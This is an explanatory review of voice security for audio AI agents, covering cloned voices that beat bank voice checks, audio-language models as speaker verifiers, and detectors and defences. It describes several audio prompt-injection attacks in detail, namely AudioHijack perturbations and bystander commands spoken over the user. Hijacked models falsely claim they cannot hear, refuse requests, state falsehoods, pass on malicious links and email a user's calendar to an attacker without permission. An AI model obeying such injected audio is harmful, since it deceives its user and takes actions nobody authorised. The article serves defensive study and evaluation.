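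Codecs, the programs that compress speech for storage or calls, made less difference to that system, with error rates between 2.88% and 4.48%. They affected other systems more. The competition entry described in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed audio but did far worse on some narrowband telephone codecs and on a neural codec combined with MP3. Neural codecs were the hardest condition for the field as a whole. They rebuild speech with a neural network, much as a synthesiser does, so genuine speech comes out with some of the irregularities that detectors use to identify fakes.

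There is less evidence about the effect of room acoustics. The audiobook volunteers recorded in many different rooms with different microphones, and teams added artificial echo to their training data. But the genuine speech was all English read from a page into a microphone, and in the identity track the fakes were fed directly into the line rather than played aloud in a room. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how these systems would perform when someone talks to a smart speaker over a running dishwasher.

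### Audio-language models as voice checkers

An audio-language model already receives the caller's voice, so a developer might hope to do without a separate speaker verifier. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (July 2026), Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues tested two open models as verifiers, using recordings from ASVspoof 5. Each model received an enrolment recording and a new one, and had to classify the new voice as the same person, a different person or a fake.

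Without special training, Qwen2-Audio was right 27.71% of the time and SALMONN 43.75%, both close to the accuracy expected from guessing among three answers. Fine-tuning raised both to about 85%, and further training brought SALMONN to 89.30%. Three conventional systems that paired a verifier with an anti-spoofing detector scored between 79.78% and 86.67%.

The training also showed that making a model better at telling speakers apart can make it worse at detecting fakes. After basic fine-tuning, SALMONN was 80.52% accurate at telling speakers apart and 96.47% accurate at detecting fakes. Savelyeva and colleagues then added a margin-based loss of the kind that speaker encoders use, which raised accuracy on speakers to 95.50% but reduced accuracy on fakes to 21.00%. Adding a separate training signal for fakes raised accuracy on them to 80.01%, and training on difficult pairs raised it to 97.19%.

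Conventional systems still did better where the operator needs an adjustable threshold. Their equal error rates were 13% to 14%, against 22% for the most accurate version of SALMONN. Savelyeva and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's probabilities for its answer words were never trained to serve as verification scores. SALMONN did better on the competition's cost measure, with 0.19 against 0.31 or more for the conventional systems. But those systems were fairly weak. The ASVspoof 5 winner scored 0.08, although it had different training data and was tested on the full test set, while SALMONN was tested on a sample and had only one enrolment recording per speaker.

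A language model can also explain its decision, which might help a bank to review disputed calls. But models trained to give reasons were 83.92% and 84.73% accurate, slightly below the 86.02% of a model trained on the same pairs to give only the answer. Savelyeva and colleagues had not yet checked whether the reasons were sound. Both base models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better without special training. Until someone shows that they do, developers should not assume that a model that can interpret speech can also recognise the speaker.

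### Cloned voices on bank telephone lines

In February 2023, a reporter used a cloned voice to get into an account at Lloyds Bank in Britain, according to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice*. The reporter made the clone with a free online service from about five minutes of speech. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and also required the account holder's date of birth. The reporter then had access to the balance and a list of recent transactions.

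The BBC's Shari Vahl repeated the experiment in November 2024 with a clone that an expert had made from a radio interview. The clone passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax, as Vahl reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*. The first calls used studio loudspeakers, but an iPad at a kitchen table also worked.

Vahl called from a phone number that the bank had on file, so an attacker would have had to steal the phone and keep it unlocked, as well as clone the voice. Vahl considers this quite possible in a street snatch. Neither reporter describes moving any money, but account details can still be valuable, because a fraudster who knows someone's recent payments can pose convincingly as their bank. Vahl's programme had interviewed a woman who was deceived this way.

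These tests show that a clone can pass, but they cover only three banks and one cloned voice per reporter, which is too few to estimate how often it happens. A strict limit on failed attempts may be a simple defence, since it might have ended the Lloyds test during the early failures, before the clone got through.

All three banks defended their systems. Lloyds told Vice that it knew about synthetic voices, was introducing countermeasures and had seen no fraud that used one. It also said that voice identification had significantly reduced fraud in telephone banking. Santander said that it, too, had seen no fraud resulting from voice identification, and that it applied further checks depending on what a customer asked for. Halifax said the feature was optional. None of the banks gave figures, and their most recent statements are two years old. Cloning was already cheap then, but criminals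 were less familiar with it than they are now.

### Voice matching on home assistants

Success rates vary widely in more systematic tests of voice assistants. For *Hello Me, Meet the Real Me*, researchers cloned the voices of 140 participants with a free tool and tried to make Google Assistant and Siri carry out sensitive actions such as phone calls. More than 30% of the attacks succeeded, and for over half of the participants, at least one attack succeeded. A Czech student thesis, *Odolnost biometrické autentizace hlasových asistentů oproti deepfakes*, reports an overall success rate of 90% against voice assistants.

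Alexa can compare a command with stored voice profiles and send an outside app a confidence level for the match. The app's developer decides what level to require. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) reports tests of synthetic commands on 20 profiles, using an app the researchers built. Alexa returned its highest confidence level for 90% of the users, so requiring that level would have added little protection. Half of the commands succeeded when the attackers had 30 seconds of the target's speech on unrelated subjects, and 80% did when they had four minutes.

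In this scenario, the attacker has already taken over a computer near the smart speaker and plays the commands through it. The attacker doesn't need access to Alexa's internal workings. The results are less certain because the team enrolled synthetic voices modelled on real speakers, to avoid handling real people's biometric data. Profiles of live people might be easier or harder to match.

He and colleagues conclude that voice profiles, as assistants used them in 2024, offered little protection against such commands. They point out that makers cannot demand a very close match, since people speak from across the room and over background noise. Liveness detection would help, but they report that assistants did not use it. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) had already shown that synthetic speech from neural networks reliably fooled a widely used speaker recognition model, and the researchers reported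 their findings to Microsoft, Amazon and the makers of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app.

### Recognition and authorisation

Even a perfect verifier would establish only who spoke. It would accept the voice of an owner who tells a friend on the phone to "just cancel the whole trip", although the owner is not talking to the agent. It would also accept the voice of an owner who reads a suspicious email aloud to a colleague, although the attacker wrote the words. A company's agent may correctly recognise an employee who has no permission to approve a payment.

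People also change their minds mid-sentence, when a voice agent may already be preparing to act. A verifier can't catch this, because it would give "Pay the invoice" and "Pay the invoice, no, wait" much the same score.

Shared devices cause another difficulty, because guests have no enrolled voice. A verifier can establish that a guest is not the owner, but not whether the owner would let the guest turn on the lights. Refusing all strangers would make a living-room speaker nearly useless, and few people would enrol every visitor. Developers can instead sort actions by risk, so that anyone can set a timer but only a resident can unlock the door. (Some systems compare the voices within a conversation without enrolment, though this shows only that the speaker has changed.)

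If an agent with a memory mistakes a guest's remark for the owner's and stores it as a preference, the error can affect tasks weeks later. The agent may also reveal the owner's private information to whoever is in the room. In their survey of audio agents, Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks, SH-Bench and VoxPrivacy, that document failures when several people share a device.

An anti-spoofing detector would also reject legitimate synthetic speech, such as the voice of a speech aid, even if the voice was built from its user's old recordings and a speaker verifier might well accept it. AI agents that phone a restaurant or an insurer for their users also use synthetic voices legitimately. A bank that wanted to serve these agents would need other proof of whom they represent, because anyone can generate the same voice.

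Software that removes background noise from calls can leave synthesiser-like traces in genuine speech, as neural codecs can. Wang, Delgado and colleagues argue that the definition of fake speech will therefore have to change. If more calls pass through such software, a detector that looks for these traces will raise more false alarms, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### Voice with a second factor

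There is still a good case for keeping voice checks. Banks compare them with security questions, whose answers criminals can often buy or look up, while much of the criticism compares them with perfect security. Even after breaking in, Vice judged that most customers were probably better off with voice identification as long as synthetic-voice fraud was rare. It made an exception for public figures, who have hours of clear speech online. Rachel Tobac, a security executive whom Vice interviewed, disagreed and urged organisations to replace voice checks with multi-factor authentication as soon as possible.

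The two positions are closer than they seem, because a voice can be one of the factors. Suppose a clone passes a voice check 80% of the time. If the attacker also needs the customer's phone and can get it in one case out of a hundred, the success rate falls to 0.8%. This assumes that passing the voice check and getting the phone are independent, which is optimistic, because a stolen, unlocked phone may well contain enough voice messages from its owner to make a clone. A date of birth adds even less protection, since data breaches have exposed so many.

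US standards have moved in the same direction. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out how people should log in to government systems. A draft allowed biometrics only as part of multi-factor authentication, according to a public comment by the Biometrics Security iTC, a group that develops security tests. At the time, the group's public tests for fake biometrics covered fingerprints, eyes, faces and veins, but not voices.

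The timing of the second factor also matters for an agent. A bank's phone system usually identifies a caller once, at the start, and then handles a few requests. An agent may work for hours after that check, and anyone who speaks near the microphone in the meantime could be treated as the verified user. The agent therefore needs fresh confirmation before it makes a payment or unlocks a door, preferably on another device that displays the exact action.

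## AudioHijack: instructions hidden in recordings

Checking the speaker's voice does not protect an agent when its rightful owner gives it the harmful audio. People ask assistants to summarise meetings, name songs and transcribe voice messages, and other people made most of that audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented in May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attack called AudioHijack. It alters recordings so that an audio-language model obeys the attacker while working for the user. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation in an ordinary audio file and does not use ultrasound, although some headlines described "inaudible sounds".

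### The attacker is not the user

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who wants forbidden content, controls the whole input and has no need to hide the attack from anyone else using the model. For example, *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes altering harmless spoken questions so that five open models produced harmful text. The average success rate ranged from 46% to 81%, depending on the set of harmful requests and the automated judge. That attack defeats a model's safety training, whereas AudioHijack may not conflict with safety training at all, because the model is allowed to send an email or decline a request.

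The attacker in AudioHijack is a third party who can change only the recording. They don't see the user's request, can't choose it, and have to avoid making the user suspicious.

Older attacks such as CommanderSong also altered sound, but only to change a speech recogniser's transcript. A recogniser only transcribes the sound it receives, so an attacker who controls the sound controls nearly everything that determines the transcript. An audio-language model combines the recording with the user's request and can answer in any form, so the same altered file has to work whether the user wants a summary, a translation or the name of the singer.

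Audio-language models are vulnerable to hidden instructions because they process speech the same way whether it is an instruction, as in a voice chat, or only material to summarise, as in a meeting recording. Audio also gives an attacker more to alter than text does, since every second contains thousands of numbers that can each be changed slightly.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). They altered images to attack two open chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and sounds to attack PandaGPT, which also accepts audio. In one example, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and received a phishing message. In others, the attacker's instruction appeared in the chatbot's first reply and then influenced the rest of the conversation, because a chatbot rereads its earlier replies each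 time it answers. The chatbot could still discuss the real content of the file.

The researchers also pointed out that cutting a chatbot off from the internet does not protect it, because a user can unknowingly give it a harmful file.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave individual examples and reported no success rates. They did not try to hide the changes, and they needed the models' weights. A user would also have seen the planted instruction in the first reply. Simply adding a spoken instruction to the sound did not work on these early chatbots, though *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) returns to that idea with newer models.

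### Thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. They tried to produce six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the recording
- refusing the user's request
- stating a falsehood
- passing on a malicious link
- taking on a different persona
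- using a tool without the user's permission

For the first five, the team chose ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 user requests not used to prepare the audio, for a total of 13,000 trials. Some requests were typed and others spoken. Three language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour, and the team averaged their verdicts.

Only three of the models could use tools. The team gave them four: web search, file download, a calendar and email. Here the attack success rate was a product of three shares:

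success = (tool called) × (call correctly written) × (call carried out with the attacker's details)

The hardest task required two steps, reading the user's calendar and then emailing the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini scored 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.59. The first factor accounted for most of its failures, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Ultravox-v5 scored 0.95 on the same task and Phi-4-Multimodal scored 0.83.

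The attack's average success rate across the models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the goal. Both the lowest and highest averages came from the tool tests, with the lowest on the two-step task. The averages for the other five kinds of misbehaviour were between 84% and 94%. Two models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, resisted falsehoods slightly better than most because they sometimes corrected the false statement later in the reply.

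SpeechGPT largely resisted, with attack success rates between 0.15 and 0.42. It converts sound into units from a fixed inventory of 1,000, while two other models that work this way have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues attribute the resistance to the small inventory. A slight change to a sound often leaves it matched to the same unit, so the attacker has fewer ways to influence the model. They did not test this explanation by changing the inventory size of an otherwise identical model. Using a small inventory for protection would also discard detail that the model might need to recognise a tune or a tone of voice.

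Despite the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title, it is unknown how many users would notice anything, because these experiments, unlike the earlier tests of altered music, involved no human listeners. The altered recordings sound as though they were made in a slightly echoing room. The team judged their quality with computed measures, one of which estimates how listeners would rate speech on a scale that ends at about 4.5. The altered speech scored 3.16, but it was compared with an echoing version of the original, not the original itself.

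### Hosted models from Microsoft and Mistral

An attacker needs the weights of the target model, or of a closely related one, to prepare the audio. Lead author Meng Chen said that preparing one signal takes about half an hour, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. The attacker then has to get the file to a user, perhaps as a podcast, a voice message or their own contribution to a recorded meeting. Some agents also fetch media from web pages and messages on their own, so the user may never choose the file.

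Many companies publish the weights of models they also sell as a service. Chen and colleagues used open copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini to prepare audio, then sent it to Microsoft's hosted version of Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's hosted versions of Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. Voxtral-Small is larger than Voxtral-Mini and has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

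| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuses the request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| States a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Passes on a malicious link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Changes persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuses a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Success was lowest where the language model differed. It was especially low for links, which are useless to the attacker unless the model reproduces them exactly. Even on Voxtral-Small, four in ten attempts led to a tool call the user had not requested.

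For each misbehaviour, the team sent 50 attempts that had already succeeded on the open copy. The rates therefore measure how often a working attack transfers, and they aren't directly comparable with the averages for the 13 open models. A real attacker could select files the same way by testing them on the open copy first. With only 50 attempts, the margin of error on a figure such as 0.58 is about 14 percentage points either way.

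The tested systems were also simpler than a consumer product. The researchers defined the tools themselves and sent the files through the companies' programming interfaces. They did not test phones, smart speakers or complete applications. Christian warns in *The Quiet Place* of a background video that takes over a phone's assistant and reaches the owner's photos and bank accounts, and presents this as something the researchers had shown to be possible. Their experiments did not include that scenario.

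The team told Microsoft and Mistral about the attack before publication, as CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* also reports. Mistral did not reply to IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study had tested the model directly, whereas developers usually build models into applications, where they can add further protection. Microsoft's point is partly fair, since an application can require approval before sending any email. But it leaves the problem to developers, who cannot change the model and may not know that instructions hidden in a recording can control it.

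The study includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chen told IEEE Spectrum that these models are much harder to attack because so little is public about their design. But such models often contain open components, like ready-made audio encoders, and the team was investigating whether an attacker could target these components. Chen also mentioned unpublished work in which the team had inserted altered audio into a live voice chat.

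### From a loudspeaker to a phone

The attack is easiest when the file reaches the model unchanged. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort sound, which can ruin a finely tuned perturbation. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) played altered noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. They had access to the model's weights and tried to make it produce an exact phrase they had chosen, such as a wake phrase or a command to send money.

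When played over the air, the attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on how the team had prepared the sound. Even with a system instruction to ignore background noise, the model still produced the chosen wake phrase every time.

Each rate comes from only ten runs of the model, so an attack that works 74% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all ten. The model also had no tools and no competing request from a user, so the experiment tested only what the model said. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that it left out real wake-word detectors and the password checks that might guard a payment. They showed that a perturbation aimed at an audio-language model can work in a real room, but an attack on a working agent would face more obstacles.

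The same noise technique can also interfere with speech recognition. The team mixed altered noise into 2,000 clips of ordinary speech. For 62.75% of them, Qwen2-Audio had lower confidence in its transcript than in 99% of its transcripts of clean speech. Random noise of similar loudness had this effect on 17.15%. This would not give an attacker control of an agent, but it could make voice commands unusable.

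### Warnings and self-checks

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from text and speech recognition. The easiest to apply is a warning in the prompt. They told Voxtral-Mini that recordings could contain hidden instructions, showed it one example of a normal exchange and one of a hijacked exchange, and asked it to ignore anything malicious. The attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except refusals and malicious links. The audio had been prepared for a model without the warning, so an attacker who didn't know about this defence would still usually have got past it.

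In a second defence, the model checks its own reply against the user's request and reports any mismatch. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. If one recording in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 144 would point to an actual attack.

Self-checking examines the text of the reply, which often looks innocent. It was better at detecting attacks when the reply was obviously malicious, but it missed nearly all the attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it could not hear. Assistants often give such replies for ordinary reasons, and a user who received one would probably just try again.

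### Why WaveGuard did not carry over

Speech recognition researchers already had a promising detector, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021). Like the double-transcription check against CommanderSong, it relies on perturbations being more fragile than ordinary speech.

For a recording *x* and a distortion *g*, WaveGuard raises an alarm when the transcripts before and after the distortion differ by more than a threshold *t*:

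edits( C(x), C(g(x)) ) / length of the longer transcript > t

*C* is the recogniser, and "edits" is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one transcript into the other. "Call the office" and "Call the officer" differ by one letter in sixteen characters, which gives a score of about 0.06. If a hidden command turned back into the original speech, the score would be much higher.

Hussain and colleagues reported that this defence reliably detected four attacks on speech recognisers. They also tested it against attackers who knew about it, since such attackers had already beaten similar defences for images. Some distortions remained effective. The best ones rebuild the sound from a compact description of what people hear. One example is linear predictive coding, which models each short stretch of speech as a source of sound passing through a filter, much as a voice passes through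 the throat and mouth.

An audio-language model gives WaveGuard no transcripts to compare. Its reply to "What is the mood of this song?" can vary in wording for harmless reasons, so counting changed letters would reveal little. Chen and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for its next token instead. If *P* is the set of probabilities for the original recording and *Q* the set for the distorted one, the difference is:

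D = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P),  where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If a distortion changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, *D* is about 0.004. If it changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, *D* is about 0.54, which would be a reason for suspicion.

The team tried four distortions: reducing the precision of the sound values, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. None reached an AUC of 0.6, so they did little better than guessing. One of them had stood up well to informed attackers in 2021, but it also fell short of 0.6 here, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

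Chen and colleagues suggest two causes. The distortions probably failed to remove the echo-like changes, so the attack kept working and its output stayed the same. The probabilities were also unstable, which makes it hard to tell an attack from ordinary variation. They tested WaveGuard's principle with a substitute for its central measurement, and a better substitute might work better. Adding a separate speech recogniser to give WaveGuard transcripts would probably not help, because the perturbation targets the audio-language model and the recogniser may well transcribe the recording correctly before and after distortion. A piece of music may also have no words to transcribe.

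Another detector tests for fragility inside the model. It hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the probabilities change, using the same formula for *D*. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and its equal error rate from 21% to 36%, with better results when it hid fewer tokens. At the 21% rate, it would flag about one harmless recording in five. The team's explanation for the detector's limited accuracy is that the altered audio makes the model so sure of its output that removing part of the sound has little effect, whereas the detector looks for a large change.

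A distortion can still be useful for cleaning the sound instead of detecting an attack. The system then gives the model the processed version, with no comparison needed. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this against their own altered noise. EnCodec, a neural codec, blocked every attack that had passed through the air, at all five compression levels tested. When they sent the original file directly, it blocked every attempt at four levels and half at the lightest compression. Even a slight change in sampling rate stopped the attacks recorded on the phone, but attacks sent as direct files still worked after small changes. Noise reduction worked against the phone recordings only at full strength, and 70% of attempts with the direct file still succeeded.

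Eugene Bagdasarian, who led the 2023 demonstration, also told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could weaken AudioHijack in practice. Chen and colleagues tested four distortions but not a neural codec, so the question is open. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that attackers can prepare for a distortion they expect, and demonstrate this in one simple case. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) studies the same problem for codecs.

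Cleaning also has drawbacks, and these tests did not measure its effect on ordinary speech. It could cause false alarms in anti-spoofing detectors, which already make errors on audio processed by neural codecs. A system that uses both cleaning and a detector should run the detector on the original audio and give the language model the cleaned copy.

### Inspecting the model's attention

The most successful detector ignores both the sound and the reply, and examines how the model arrived at its answer. When a language model generates a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. For earlier token *i*, the weight is:

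wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√n) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ/√n)

The vector *q* represents the kind of information relevant at this point, *kᵢ* represents the kind that token *i* contains, and *n* is the length of these vectors. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the input means less for the rest. Each layer of the model does this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

An AudioHijack recording draws the model's attention away from the user's request, which normally gets much of it. To detect this, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention on the request from the attention on the recording for every head in every layer. They reduced these differences to a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier on them to separate normal recordings from altered ones. Its precision was 0.98 and its recall, the share of attacks caught, was 0.93.

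They then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and drew less attention to the recording. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 7% to 31%. The attack success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. This was only one way to adapt, and a more determined attacker might find a better one.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the recordings in the test were attacks, a precision of 0.98 implies a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. If only one recording in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 5% of alarms would then be real, and fewer than 1% against the informed attacker. The detector could be accurate enough to trigger a minor precaution, such as asking the user before the agent sends an email, but not to block recordings automatically.

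The detector has to distinguish the recording from the request. This is easy when a user uploads a file and types a question, but harder in a live conversation, where both arrive through one microphone. The detector also needs the attention weights, which companies do not normally give to developers who use a hosted model. Microsoft and Mistral could run such a check on their own services, but an application developer following Microsoft's advice to add more protection could not.

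## A second voice speaking over the user

AudioHijack depends on a recording that the user gives to the agent. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, released in July 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues study a more direct attack, in which a bystander plays a second command while the user talks to an agent. The microphone picks up both, and the agent may carry out the bystander's command as if the user had given it.

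### Why an open microphone differs from a file

A developer can distinguish an uploaded recording from the user's request. When two people talk at once, however, both voices arrive in a single audio stream, through the same channel the user uses to give instructions. Nothing in the stream marks one voice as the user's and the other as outside material.

The attack is black-box, and the user doesn't have to open anything. But the attacker has to get sound to the microphone while the agent is listening, and can't control what the user says or time the command perfectly.

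A wake word gives no protection because it only controls when the agent starts listening, and the user has already said it. Designers have also tried to make people repeat it less often. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) proposed letting a device listen again straight after a request, so that its owner could add another without the wake word. The newest systems listen throughout a conversation. ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) describes one in the company's Doubao app.

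Companies train these models to ignore bystanders. ByteDance says that in noisy conditions its model responds by mistake half as often as the previous type. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports that its model responded to background speech in 13.0% of cases on a public test, down from 73.0% for the previous version. Both results concern people who are not trying to reach the agent, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would ignore an attacker who is trying to.

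Models also confuse speakers because they rely more on the words than on the voices. In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had a second person interrupt a user's request. The right response was to take account of a useful interruption and ignore any other. Five models, including ChatGPT-4o-audio, did this in only 19% to 24% of cases. When the researchers gave the models the same words in a single voice, ChatGPT-4o-audio's replies barely changed, with a similarity score of 0.93 out of 1. If a user says "Book the early train" and somebody else says "No, the late one", such a model may treat the second instruction as the user's own correction.

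### Eleven agents in a sandbox

Liu and colleagues built AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark of 2,160 audio samples covering eight task scenarios: smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system settings. Each sample combines a user's harmless request with an attacker's harmful command, both in synthetic audio. In one, the user wants the air conditioning turned up while the attacker wants the burglar alarm turned off. The samples use ten kinds of attack sound, from the kind of ultrasound used in DolphinAttack to audible speech that a person would struggle to follow.

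The researchers gave each agent the user's request alone, then the version with both voices, and used another language model, Qwen-Max, to help compare the results. They acknowledge that Qwen-Max's judgments may be biased.

The main results come from a sandbox where the agents had more than 50 simulated tools, so the attacks moved no real money and disabled no real alarms. An attack counted as successful if the agent's response and tool calls followed the attacker's command. A commercial product might ask for confirmation, refuse the call or not offer the tool at all.

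| Agent | Attack success rate | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning off | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.4% | 79.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.6% | 82.0% | 26.3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.1% | 87.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 65.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
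| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.3% | 66.5% | 12.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.9% | 61.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

The average success rate was 69.10% against Gemini 3 Pro and 49.37% across all eleven agents. The rate across all agents ranged from under 6% to over 80%, depending on the kind of sound.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looks the safest, but it also failed at most ordinary requests when nobody was attacking it. Liu and colleagues call this pattern a capability paradox, in which models that understand speech better may also understand the attacker better. The figures mostly fit this explanation, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the eleven agents between completing the user's task without an attack and obeying the attacker. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which was the best at ordinary requests, had a below-average attack success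 rate.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed under attack add up to 110%, so the agent must have done what both voices asked in at least one trial in ten. A user who gets the expected result has little reason to check whether the agent did anything else.

The benchmark does not cover newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT Realtime 2.1, so the ranking is already dated.

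### Human listeners and a commercial phone

A second voice is less useful to an attacker if the user hears it and stops the agent. Liu and colleagues tested whether people would notice, using 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, all with normal hearing. The volunteers asked a Doubao AI Smartphone to check the weather and plan a route while the team played attack sounds. The tests took place indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. They made 600 judgements in all.

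Volunteers seldom noticed the inaudible attacks, about 60% of which succeeded, but they often noticed distorted sounds. When speech was hard to follow, they tended to hear a voice without understanding what it said.

Twenty people from one laboratory are too few to show how the public would react, and the study included no children, who can often hear higher frequencies than adults. The researchers describe it as a focused test of perception and not a survey of the population.

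The phone also provided the main evidence from outside the sandbox. In one trial in an office, a user asked about the weather and a travel route, and a hidden command made the assistant turn on live location sharing in a map app and text the link to the attacker's phone. This shows that the attack can cause a harmful action on a product people can buy, but a single trial on one phone model can't show how often that would happen. The researchers reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, among others, but do not claim that either team confirmed or fixed the problem.

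### Separating the voices and comparing them

Ordinary speaker verification does not work for guests, who have never enrolled. The defence that Liu and colleagues propose, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), needs no enrolled voiceprint because it compares the voices in a recording with each other. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network called MossFormer2 splits the recording into two tracks, a dominant one, which CADV takes to be the user, and a secondary one. If the secondary track is nearly silent, CADV lets the recording through.
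2. A second network, CAM++, turns each track into a voice embedding.
3. CADV measures the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A low score suggests two different speakers.
4. Speech recognition software transcribes the secondary track to check for meaningful speech, so that a laugh or a stray "hmm" does not raise an alarm.

CADV blocks the input only if all the checks point to an attack:

block if r > δ and cos(e₁, e₂) < τ(r) and the secondary track contains meaningful speech

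Here *r* is the loudness of the secondary track divided by that of the dominant one, δ is the level below which the secondary track counts as silence, and e₁ and e₂ are the tracks' embeddings. The similarity threshold τ varies with *r* because a faint voice gives a less reliable embedding. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the similarity between the two tracks is 0.25. CADV then blocks the input if the secondary track contains a sentence. If the similarity were 0.80, CADV would treat both tracks as the same person's voice and let the input through.

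CADV detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the kind of sound, and more than 80% for several kinds. It reduced the average attack success rate across the ten kinds from about 49% to about 14%, but 34% of attacks using one kind of sound still succeeded.

The team also compared CADV with two defences that add text to the model's prompt, though only on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The prompts reduced the number of successful attacks, but CADV reduced it further, probably because instructing a model to ignore other speakers doesn't give it the ability to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues found much the same with ordinary interruptions. When they instructed Qwen2.5-Omni how to treat the second speaker, its share of correct responses rose only from 24% to 37%, partly because it ignored second speakers indiscriminately. Training the model on examples that forced it to listen for a change of voice raised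 the share to 83%. On real recordings, the trained model responded correctly 60% of the time, up from 17%.

### False alarms in company

CADV's weakness is that people who aren't attackers also talk near phones. Liu and colleagues tested CADV on harmless requests mixed with background recordings from six places, using 200 requests per place.

| Background | Harmless requests blocked | False alarm rate |
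|---|---|---|
| Public station | 0 | 0% |
| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5% |
| Bus | 2 | 1% |
| Park | 3 | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14% |
| Office meeting | 70 | 35% |

The last step explains the high rates in the cafeteria and the meeting, where a second voice is common. It checks whether the secondary track contains meaningful speech, but not whether the speech is a command or is addressed to the agent, so it can mistake a colleague discussing the budget for an attacker. In that meeting room, the defence would block three or four of every ten requests a user made.

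The low figures are also less certain than they look. With no false alarms in 200 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm a suspicious request, though they accept that this would be a nuisance. If the agent asked aloud, the second voice could answer, so a button on the screen would be safer.

### Which voice to obey

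CADV can detect that two people are talking, but it treats the louder one as the user. Another way to identify the user without enrolment is to follow whoever said the wake word. *End-to-end Anchored Speech Recognition* (2019) used the voice that said "Alexa" as a reference for the rest of the request. This reduced transcription errors by 12% to 15% when there was speech from other people or media in the background. A wake word can be a poor reference, though, because it is very short and noise or another voice may cover part of it.

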